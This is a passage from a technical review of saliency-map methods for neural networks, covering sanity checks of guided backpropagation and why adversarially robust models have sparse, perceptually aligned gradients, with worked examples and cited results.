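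Their direct tests are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each class and measured the distance between the two maps. On VGG-16, a 16-layer network, the average distance was much larger for the vanilla gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

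The tests do not establish Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient, unlike the other two methods, highlights the pixels that matter for the class. The gradient of an ordinary network fluctuates sharply anyway, so its change on the altered panda may have little to do with the new label. The distance between the gradient maps of two classes was also large in an untrained VGG-16, which had not learned any classes. The near-identity of the guided maps is stronger evidence that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class.

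Nie and colleagues also tested which layers' trained weights affect the guided map. They loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As more convolutional layers had trained weights, more of the background vanished from the map. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, using trained instead of random weights in the fully connected layers above made almost no difference. When only the first layer had random weights, the map became blurry.

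### The randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. A method meant to help someone debug a model should give different maps when the model changes. In one version of the test, they progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original maps. In another, they randomized a single layer at a time and left the others trained. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and on small networks for handwritten digits and for pictures of clothing.

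The vanilla gradient passed the test, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. For integrated gradients, the outcome depended on the measure. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the new map.

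Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced that last result to the multiplication by the image. Without it, the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomization fell to about half, and every method they tested that leaves the gradient unmodified became sensitive to the weights. Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so its failure must come from the backward rule.

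In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Its guided maps differed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only those maps might well have found them plausible.

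Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, and they warned against judging maps by eye. That warning applies to any clean map, including one from a robust model. But the objection to the backward rule does not apply to robust models, because their maps come from the unmodified gradient.

Part of the result was wrong because a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the first test and confirmed the bug. With correct code, randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 still left the guided map unchanged. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that the map depends on the early layers and hardly at all on the last ones.

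### What the convergence argument covers

Sixt and colleagues also give a proof that methods must become insensitive to the class if they divide a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignore the negative ones. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation. In the methods it covers, each step of the backward pass multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

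For example, suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Starting from class 1, the scores go from (1, 0) to (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44) and (0.52, 0.48). Starting from class 2, they reach (0.48, 0.52) after the same three layers. Each layer mixes the scores further, so the two maps soon become indistinguishable.

The theorem covers Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that uses only positive contributions. It requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions, while in convolutional layers the convergence is slower and partly local. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, this version of LRP produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel".

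Sixt and colleagues use different evidence for other methods. They argue that PatternNet, which replaces the weights with estimated signal directions, converges by comparing it to a standard procedure for finding a matrix's dominant direction. They rely on measurements for the related PatternAttribution and for LRP with a moderate share of negative contributions. DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative scores affect each other, did not converge.

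The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, DeconvNet or the related method RectGrad. Their backward pass applies a ReLU to the signal, so it is not a chain of fixed matrices, and its weights can be negative. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. They still tested these methods by starting the backward pass from two random vectors and comparing the resulting signals at lower layers. The two signals pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, for every modified method except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. So guided backpropagation's loss of information from the upper layers has been observed in particular networks but proved only for random weights.

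### Does a different task rescue the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of tasks in the weight test. A handwritten-digit image contains only the digit, so a map that highlights it could be right for the trained network and also natural for a random one. If so, we would learn nothing about the method from finding that the two networks' maps are similar. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

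They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore something visible. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs in one image, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the first kind of object determined the label, and they fine-tuned an 18-layer network to about 77% accuracy on this task. In the example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the digit network and the shape for the shape network. It highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both objects for a random network. The vanilla gradient did equally well.

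Yona and Greenfeld support this with example pictures, not similarity scores, but the pictures are enough to refute the claim that guided maps never depend on training. The pictures also fit the partial-recovery account well. A network that never needs the baboon can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers, which removes it from the guided map. The more damaging results concerned whether the map changes with the class or with the upper layers of one trained network, and the redesigned tasks do not test either.

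### Is the test itself sound?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does badly when the network's weights are randomized, but it does well at finding regions that matter to the trained network. For 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. The class probability fell substantially further when the regions were scored by guided backpropagation than when they were scored by the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, or integrated gradients.

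They give several reasons to distrust the randomization test. The usual measure of structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, so two maps of independent random noise score close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. The vanilla gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, so it may pass the test as much because it is grainy as because it depends on the weights.

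Randomizing the top layers of a network also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the output cannot depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, randomization may change the logits only slightly. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a 34-layer network with skip connections and found that its 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated.

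Regions with strong activations will also often dominate the map, whatever the top layers are, because random weights rarely let weak activations outweigh strong ones in the input to a unit. Binder and colleagues proved a bound on how often this happens. If a group of strong activations contributes positively, an equally large group of activations ten times weaker outweighs it with a probability of only about 3%.

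These arguments show that a faithful map should keep some similarity, and that methods should not be ranked by how far their similarity falls. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the map. But their arguments do not explain why the guided map should stay almost the same. Pixels that the lower layers ignore should remain dark, but the values of pixels they respond to should change in sign and relative size when random weights replace the trained ones in the layers above. Skip connections cannot explain the similarity either, because VGG-16 has none. The comparison between two classes involves no random weights, so these objections do not apply to it.

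The blurring test is also weaker evidence for guided backpropagation than it looks. Guided maps mostly mark fine detail and edges, which blurring removes, and the comparison did not include an edge detector. A map that outlined the main object without using the network might have done well too. The test also measured only one class probability per image, so it did not penalise maps that are the same for every class.

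### The map as information the network kept

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose that a guided map shows the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than scoring pixels by importance. On this reading, the map would naturally look like a filtered version of the image.

Their theory treats guided backpropagation, RectGrad, Deep Taylor Decomposition and the positive version of LRP as methods that discard negative terms in the backward pass. They extend the recovery theorem from Gaussian weights to any random weights with mean zero and no preferred direction. A second theorem, for hidden units with orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, supports the idea that alignment in the upper layers improves alignment in the lower ones. The weights of a random VGG-16 nearly meet these conditions,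 but those of a trained one depart from them.

Zheng and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the map and the image, a measure Etmann and colleagues had introduced for robust models. As they applied the modified rule to more layers of VGG-16, starting from the top, the maps became steadily more aligned with the image. Random weights drawn evenly from a ring, which have no preferred direction, worked about as well as Gaussian ones. Alignment was clearly worse with weights drawn evenly from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, which have preferred directions.

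This result extends the older theorem by Nie and colleagues, which gave Gaussian weights only as a sufficient condition, though Zheng and colleagues present it as evidence against that work. Zheng and colleagues also set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomizing them, and the guided maps lost much of their content. They count this against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which they read as predicting no change. However, the convergence theorem never covered guided backpropagation, and it excludes some of the very sparse matrices that this procedure can create.

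Their test of the strong-activation argument is more informative. They sent signals back from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed in the lower layers but not in the higher layers. Activation size therefore cannot be the main reason guided maps survive randomization near the output.

Zheng and colleagues also fed guided maps back into an 18-layer network as if they were images, using CIFAR-10. The network was more accurate on images for which the evidence for the predicted class stayed similar than on those for which it changed a lot. They then tested networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. The guided maps highlighted the triggers in all four attacks, and for two of the attacks, the map alone was enough to reproduce the network's decision.

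So guided maps can contain information that the network needs, but they can also contain information that it doesn't use in its decision. In the two-pixel network, change the output weights for class 1 to (1, 1, −1, −0.5). The first and third units now cancel for every value of the first pixel, so the logit does not depend on that pixel, even though its value reaches the hidden layer. The guided map is still (1, 1). The same thing happens on a larger scale in an untrained network, which passes on most of the image without having learned to decide anything.

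### What remains of the criticism

Guided backpropagation's maps change with the weights of the convolutional layers and with the task, so the broad claim that they are independent of the model does not hold. A bug in the original code had made them look more independent than they are. But in the trained networks that Nie, Sixt and their colleagues tested, the maps hardly depended on the class or on the last layers, and none of the replies offers evidence against this. The vanilla gradient does not have this defect, although its good results in the randomization tests are weak evidence in its favor, since noise would pass them too.

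This limits what someone can learn from a guided map of the harbour photographs. If the date stamp is bright and the water is dark, the convolutional layers probably preserve the stamp and discard much of the water. The map doesn't show whether the stamp raises the "boat" logit, lowers it or has no effect on it. Covering the stamp and running the network again would test that more directly.

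## How do the gradients change when a model is trained to be robust?

The gradient map of a robust model is the plain gradient, computed the same way as for a standard model, and only the network's weights differ. In published examples, the standard model's map shows scattered dots, while the robust model's map shows lines and patches that follow the object in the photograph. Researchers first noticed this difference by looking at the maps, and much of the evidence is still visual.

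### The first observations

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, started from a complaint about SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. If a network is sensitive to background pixels, a method that smooths this sensitivity away may hide a real weakness. They preferred to train the network so that its gradient needed no smoothing, using a penalty that dates from 1992:

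$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages large input gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried this on small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, printed letters and photographed house numbers. The penalised networks had smoother gradients that seemed easier to read, though the two wrote that they could not "make any quantitative claims" about this. (Their test with people concerned the networks' adversarial examples, not the maps.)

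The same experiments give reason to doubt that robustness itself makes the maps cleaner. The penalised networks had the cleanest gradients but still seemed vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them. Adversarially trained networks had gradients only slightly more readable than those of standard networks. However, that training used single-step gradient attacks. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that networks trained this way can become vulnerable again when larger perturbations are allowed.

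Tsipras and colleagues trained against the stronger, multi-step PGD attack and saw a much larger change. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". On the simplified ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget let the attack change each pixel value by at most 0.005, just over one of the 255 brightness steps. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other visible features, while the standard models' gradients looked like noise.

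Their pictures show the gradient of the loss, not of a logit. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, the two are related by

$$\nabla_x L=-\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x\,(z_y-z_k)$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and p_k and z_k are the probability and logit of another class k. The loss gradient therefore shows which pixels separate the correct class from its likeliest rivals. It is also tiny whenever the model is confident and right, but rescaling each map for display hides this.

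Tsipras and colleagues did not score the resemblance and called these experiments "only exploratory". They argued that people ignore such small perturbations, so a model trained to ignore them should rely on features that people also see. Two years later, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that claims of this kind still rested mostly on visualisations, and that they knew of no formal validation. They also cautioned that a model can become too insensitive, keeping its answer after a change that is small in the chosen norm but that, to a person, turns the image into a different class.

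### Alignment and the distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual judgement with a number. For a score f, they defined the alignment between an image and its gradient as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}=\|x\|\;|\cos\angle(x,\nabla f(x))|$$

The division removes the gradient's size, so only its direction affects the alignment. Alignment is highest when the gradient is a copy of the image or of its negative.

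For a linear classifier that classifies by the sign of f(x) = w·x, the alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where f = 0. A perturbation e reaches the boundary when w·e = −w·x. Since |w·e| ≤ ‖w‖‖e‖, the length of e must be at least |w·x|/‖w‖, and a step parallel to w achieves this minimum. The gradient of f is w, so this distance is also α(x). For the image (3, 4), both quantities are 3 with weights (1, 0) and 5 with weights (3, 4), the largest possible value for this image.

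Alignment and distance to the boundary can differ when a linear classifier has a constant term. If f(x) = x₁ − 2, the distance from (3, 4) to the boundary is 1, but the alignment is still 3. A linear classifier also has the same gradient for every image, so its saliency map cannot change with the object shown. The linear case alone therefore cannot explain the maps of robust networks.

ReLU networks are similar to linear classifiers in one useful way. Without constant terms (biases), doubling every pixel value doubles the logits, and any function that scales like this satisfies f(x) = x·∇f(x). Let g be the gradient of the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of its nearest rival, and let β be the part of the gap that comes from the biases. The gap is then x·g + β. If the network stayed linear all the way to the boundary, the distance would be

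$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot g+\beta|}{\|g\|}\;\le\;\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

The first term on the right is the alignment for the gap. If the distance grows enough, the right-hand side must grow too, but the growth could come entirely from the bias term.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks trained with the gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths, then attacked 1,000 images per network to estimate the distances. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance on ImageNet, but levelled off after an initial rise on MNIST.

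The results for individual images were less favourable. On MNIST, images further from the boundary had clearly higher alignment, but on ImageNet no network showed a visible correlation between distance and alignment. The linear estimate of distance agreed closely with the distances found by a strong attack on both datasets, so a poor estimate cannot explain the missing correlation.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinearity. In the weakly penalised ImageNet networks, the typical size of x·g was only about 40% of the logit gap, so the biases had a large influence. In the most strongly penalised ones it was almost 100%, which suggests that the penalty made these networks behave more like the linear example. On MNIST, the networks started close to that example and moved away from it as the penalty grew. The alignment stopped rising at about the point where x·g suddenly dropped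 as a share of the logit gap.

On ImageNet, the signed product of image and gradient had a median of about zero. Strengthening the image's own pattern therefore lowered the logit about as often as it raised it, and the rising median alignment reflects a wider spread of positive and negative values. The spread could widen even if the map didn't follow any object, because photographs are largely smooth, and a gradient made of random smooth blobs would typically have a larger product with a photograph, positive or negative, than pixel-level noise would. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from gradients becoming less grainy, although the example maps of the most robust network do show recognisable animals.

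Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, and point out that alignment depends on how the pixel values are coded. For example, the day-or-night classifier's map is a uniform grey, yet for a photograph with half its pixels at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the cosine between image and gradient is 0.86. If the photograph's average brightness is subtracted first, the cosine is 0. Many pipelines subtract some average from their images.

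### Drawing with the gradient

If a gradient points towards features that a person would recognise, following it for many steps should produce an image of them. Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed that large adversarial perturbations computed on robust models often turned images into convincing examples of another class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate images. They started from a blurry random image with the same pixel averages and correlations as photographs of the desired class. Then they used PGD to lower the classifier's loss for that class while staying within a set ℓ2 distance of the starting image.

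Following the gradient of a robust ImageNet classifier produced images that looked like members of the target class, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches into realistic images of animals. With a standard classifier, following the gradient mostly adds what looks like noise.

The ImageNet pictures beat those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one common measure of image quality but did much worse on another. Their Inception Score, which rewards varied images that a separate classifier labels confidently, was 259, against 233 for BigGAN. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones statistically, was 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the high Inception Score. Their pictures are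 in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the separate classifier may be confident for the wrong reasons.

This is stronger evidence than a few gradient maps, because a person can check whether the result looks like a dog without deciding how a map of a dog should look. But it is less direct, because a generated image combines many gradients taken at different points, and noise in the individual steps can cancel out. A recognisable image therefore does not guarantee that the map for any one photograph is clean.

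Robustness also does not guarantee that the gradient highlights the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then used them to turn images of one into the other. The ℓ2-robust model added and removed stripes, but the ℓ∞-robust model did not give meaningful conversions. They attributed this failure to the task being so simple that a model can rely on features such as the background.

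### Robustness without adversarial training

Training with gradient penalties had already produced the effect without adversarial examples. This is not entirely separate evidence, though, because Lunk and colleagues show that adversarial training also acts partly as a penalty on the size of the gradient. They use this to explain why the maps are sparse.

Randomized smoothing guarantees robustness to perturbations up to a certain size, which adversarial training normally does not. Its classifier averages a network's output over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so it is a smoothed function like the one behind SmoothGrad. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest average probabilities, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and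 p₂ = 0.1, that length is 0.64.

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) repeated the image-drawing experiments with a smoothed ResNet50 trained with random noise but no adversarial attacks. The pictures again resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. One image, for example, contained several overlapping solar dishes. The pictures tended to show one complete object when the noise level σ was larger and scattered parts when it was smaller.

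Kaur and colleagues followed the average of the logit's gradients at 20 noisy copies of the image, which is SmoothGrad applied to the underlying network. The effect could therefore come from the averaging, from training on noisy images, or from both. With one noisy copy per step, the pictures were only slightly less developed, which suggests that the effect comes from the training. But a search of 300 steps also averages over noise if each step draws a new sample, and they did not try the same averaging on a network trained without noise. A theorem in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also supports some role for the training, because it connects training on Gaussian noise to an objective that aligns gradients.

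Another approach is to build a limit on sensitivity into the network. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so its slope never exceeds 1 in any direction. If a two-class network classifies inputs by the sign of such a function, the distance from x to the decision boundary is at least |f(x)|. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of pairing up two sets of points to minimize the total distance between partners.

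They proved that, for the ideal solution, the nearest point on the boundary is x − f(x)∇f(x) when the classes are far enough apart, just as for a linear classifier with weights of length 1. They also proved that continuing in the same direction leads to the image's partner in the other class. The gradient therefore shows how to turn a typical member of one class into one of the other, which explains why it might look meaningful to a person. In practice, following the gradient opened closed mouths in portraits and turned one item of clothing into another. The changes were less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because its 1,000 classes make the pairing much harder.

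Serrurier and colleagues also compared their ImageNet maps with records of which parts of the photographs people find important for recognising the object. Their networks' maps matched these records more closely than those of any of over 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match them. They conclude that their networks are less prone to rely on spurious features, but the match alone does not show this. A more direct test replaces groups of pixels with noise and correlates the pixels' saliency scores with the drop in the network's output. On ImageNet, the plain gradient scored 0.240 for their network and 0.004 for the standard one. For cats and dogs, the figures were much closer, at 0.091 and 0.080.

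Their evidence that their networks do not need SmoothGrad is also weaker than it looks. They cite the near-zero distance between SmoothGrad maps and plain gradient maps, but on ImageNet that distance was 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ for their network and 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the standard one, so by this measure the standard network hardly needs averaging either. The two kinds of network also differed in their loss and activation function, so the results do not show the effect of the Lipschitz limit alone. The limit lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for the standard network.

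Networks can also be trained directly to have saliency maps that small perturbations do not change, as *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) did in an MNIST experiment. The maps of unperturbed digits improved too, with little effect on accuracy. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust to attack. Better alignment gave greater robustness.

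Such different methods give similar results, so the effect does not require adversarial examples in training. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that the common cause is off-manifold robustness, meaning lower sensitivity to changes that make an image unrealistic.

### How much robustness, and on which images?

Training with even a small perturbation budget changes the gradients. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small budget so that it stayed accurate, and found its gradients structured enough to generate images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained models with very large budgets by starting from networks already robust to smaller ones. They report that larger budgets gave more interpretable maps. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from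 87% at a budget of 8/255 to 75% at 16/255 and 33% at 32/255.

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, found that more robustness did not always improve gradient maps. They trained an 18-layer network on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion, including melanoma, and judged the maps by eye, using only correctly classified images. As the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 4, the maps became sharper and concentrated on the lesion, but at 8 or more they became noisy. The best budget differed from image to image.

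The maps also differed between networks that Margeloiu and colleagues had trained identically except for the random seed. They took this as a sign that saliency methods are brittle, but it could equally mean that the networks had learned different things. The maps they list as failures, such as those that highlight body hair or dark areas, are ambiguous in the same way. Hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the network may still have responded to it, in which case highlighting it was correct.

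When they covered one square patch of the image at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted probability, the robust networks with budgets of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 gave incoherent maps. Only the network with a budget of 4.5 gave maps that consistently highlighted the lesion. This is a reason to be wary of the clean gradient maps, which can look well focused on the lesion at budgets where covering other parts of the skin still affects the prediction.

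Margeloiu and colleagues also froze the early layers of a robust network and retrained the later ones with ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 3% and the maps became less noisy. This suggests that the early layers largely determine how noisy the maps are, much as they determine the picture in guided backpropagation.

### Models that match images with text

The experiments so far mostly used convolutional networks that choose from a fixed list of classes. OpenAI's CLIP instead scores how well an image matches any text, so its input gradient shows which pixel changes would improve the match. *CLIPAG* (2023) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder. The gradients had looked meaningless before fine-tuning, but afterward they resembled what the text described, clearly enough to generate images from text without a separate image generator.

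*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a similar contrast. When the pixels of a noisy grey image were adjusted to match a text, ordinary CLIP models mainly produced noise, while robust ones produced recognisable features of the subjects, which included paintings and public figures. Like the images generated with robust classifiers, these result from many gradient steps, so they are only indirect evidence about the saliency map of a single photograph. They do extend the effect beyond fixed classes, but none of these experiments tested whether robust training also makes gradients more readable for text, sound or tabular inputs.

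## Why are the gradients of robust models sparse?

For small perturbations, adversarial training works almost like a penalty on the gradient. The norm that limits the perturbation determines which norm of the gradient the training penalises. With the common ℓ∞ limit, the penalty is lowest for gradients that are large on a few pixels and close to zero elsewhere.

### How much an attack can raise the loss

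Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about δ·g, the sum of each pixel's change times its derivative. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the sum is largest when each value moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot g=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points in the direction of g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. The dual norm of g is the largest value of δ·g over all δ of norm at most 1. The ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

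The ℓ1 norm of the gradient can be large even if every derivative is small. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a derivative of size 0.01, changing one value by 4/255 raises the loss by at most 0.00016. Changing all of them by that much in the worst directions raises it by about 0.48. If the directions were random, most of the effects on the loss would cancel.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) showed that training on equal parts clean and attacked images amounts, to first order, to adding ε/2 times the dual norm of g to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For larger perturbations, the curvature of the loss could matter more than its slope, but in the paper's experiments the average gradient norm tracked vulnerability closely.

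Parts of this result are older. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) derived the ℓ1 penalty on the weights for logistic regression. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) extended the penalty to the gradient of the loss, but called it unnatural because it does not treat all directions alike. A gradient of Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if only one entry is nonzero, and about 55 if it is spread evenly over 3,072 entries. This unequal treatment is the proposed reason the maps are sparse.

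### An example with two pixels

Suppose a linear model must give the image (1, 0.5) a score of 1. Many pairs of weights do this, including the two below. The last two columns show how much an attack of size 0.1 can lower the score.

| Weights | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.089 |

The first pair resists the ℓ∞ attack better because the attack can change both pixels by the full 0.1, but one of them has zero weight. The brighter pixel also adds more to the score per unit of weight, so the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm puts all the weight there. The second pair, which is the image multiplied by 0.8, resists the ℓ2 attack better and has the smallest ℓ2 norm of all solutions. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so resistance to ℓ∞ attacks gives a map with one bright pixel,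 and resistance to ℓ2 attacks gives a scaled copy of the image.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön proved this for linear regression with more weights than data points (*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, 2022). Below a certain budget, adversarial training finds the weights with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the data exactly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues gave a formula for that budget (*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, 2023). In the example, it is 1 for ℓ∞ attacks, enough to turn the whole image black. With any larger budget, the best weights are zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ training gave nearly the same sparse weights as the Lasso, a standard method that penalises the ℓ1 norm.

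Classifiers behave a little differently, because they only have to get the sign of the score right. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied linear classifiers on data separable by a straight boundary in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. With a small enough ℓ2 budget, the weights converge to the same direction as in standard training, but faster. With an ℓ∞ budget, they converge to the direction that maximizes the ℓ2 distance to the boundary after the worst attack. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves this for any constant step size, whereas the earlier proof needed extremely small steps.

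For the image (1, 0.5), standard training gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.5. The ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from each pixel that has a positive weight, so the ratio becomes 1 − ε to 0.5 − ε. With ε = 0.25 it is 3 to 1, and once ε reaches 0.5 the second pixel gets no weight. The map therefore becomes sparser as ε grows, and the weaker pixel disappears first.

### Weak features and the first measurements

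Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, found a similar threshold in training. They defined a feature's strength as the average of its value times the label (+1 or −1), after centring the feature midway between its two class averages. For a one-layer model, they proved that an average training step under ℓ∞ attack shrinks the combined weights of a group of features if the group's strength is below ε. The further the strength is below ε, the faster the weights shrink. The proof assumes the group is independent of all other features within each class, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels in a photograph. It also covers only a single step, not the weights at the end of training.

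They then compared how much the Gini index rose with adversarial training and with ordinary training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary model, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Model | ℓ∞ adversarial training | ℓ1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | deep network | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | deep network | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
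| CIFAR-10 | deep network | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |
| Mushrooms | logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spam e-mail | logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |

The weight penalty worked about as well as adversarial training for logistic regression, where the gradient is proportional to the weights, but it did little for deep networks. A deep network's gradient is a sum of products of weights along many paths, so it can be dense even if many individual weights are zero. Adversarial training affects the gradient more directly.

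These figures are for integrated gradients, not plain gradients, so the input image contributes to the sparsity. Comparing models on the same images reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For plain gradients, Bhusal and colleagues later measured a rise in sparsity from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for one-layer models with a convex loss, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a term they call explanation stability. This term is the largest sum of absolute integrated-gradients scores that a permitted perturbation can produce, with the original image as the baseline. By completeness, the signed scores add up to the change in the loss. The worst perturbation makes them all positive, so the term is the rise in the loss under attack, divided among the pixels. It does not directly measure whether the saliency map changes.

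### What counts as sparse

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), Hurley and Rickard tested measures of sparsity against six criteria. One is that moving some of the total from a large value to a small one must lower the measure. Only the Gini index met all six, as *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) reports. Two other measures are common for saliency maps. The Hoyer measure compares the two norms of a map with d values:

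$$H(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

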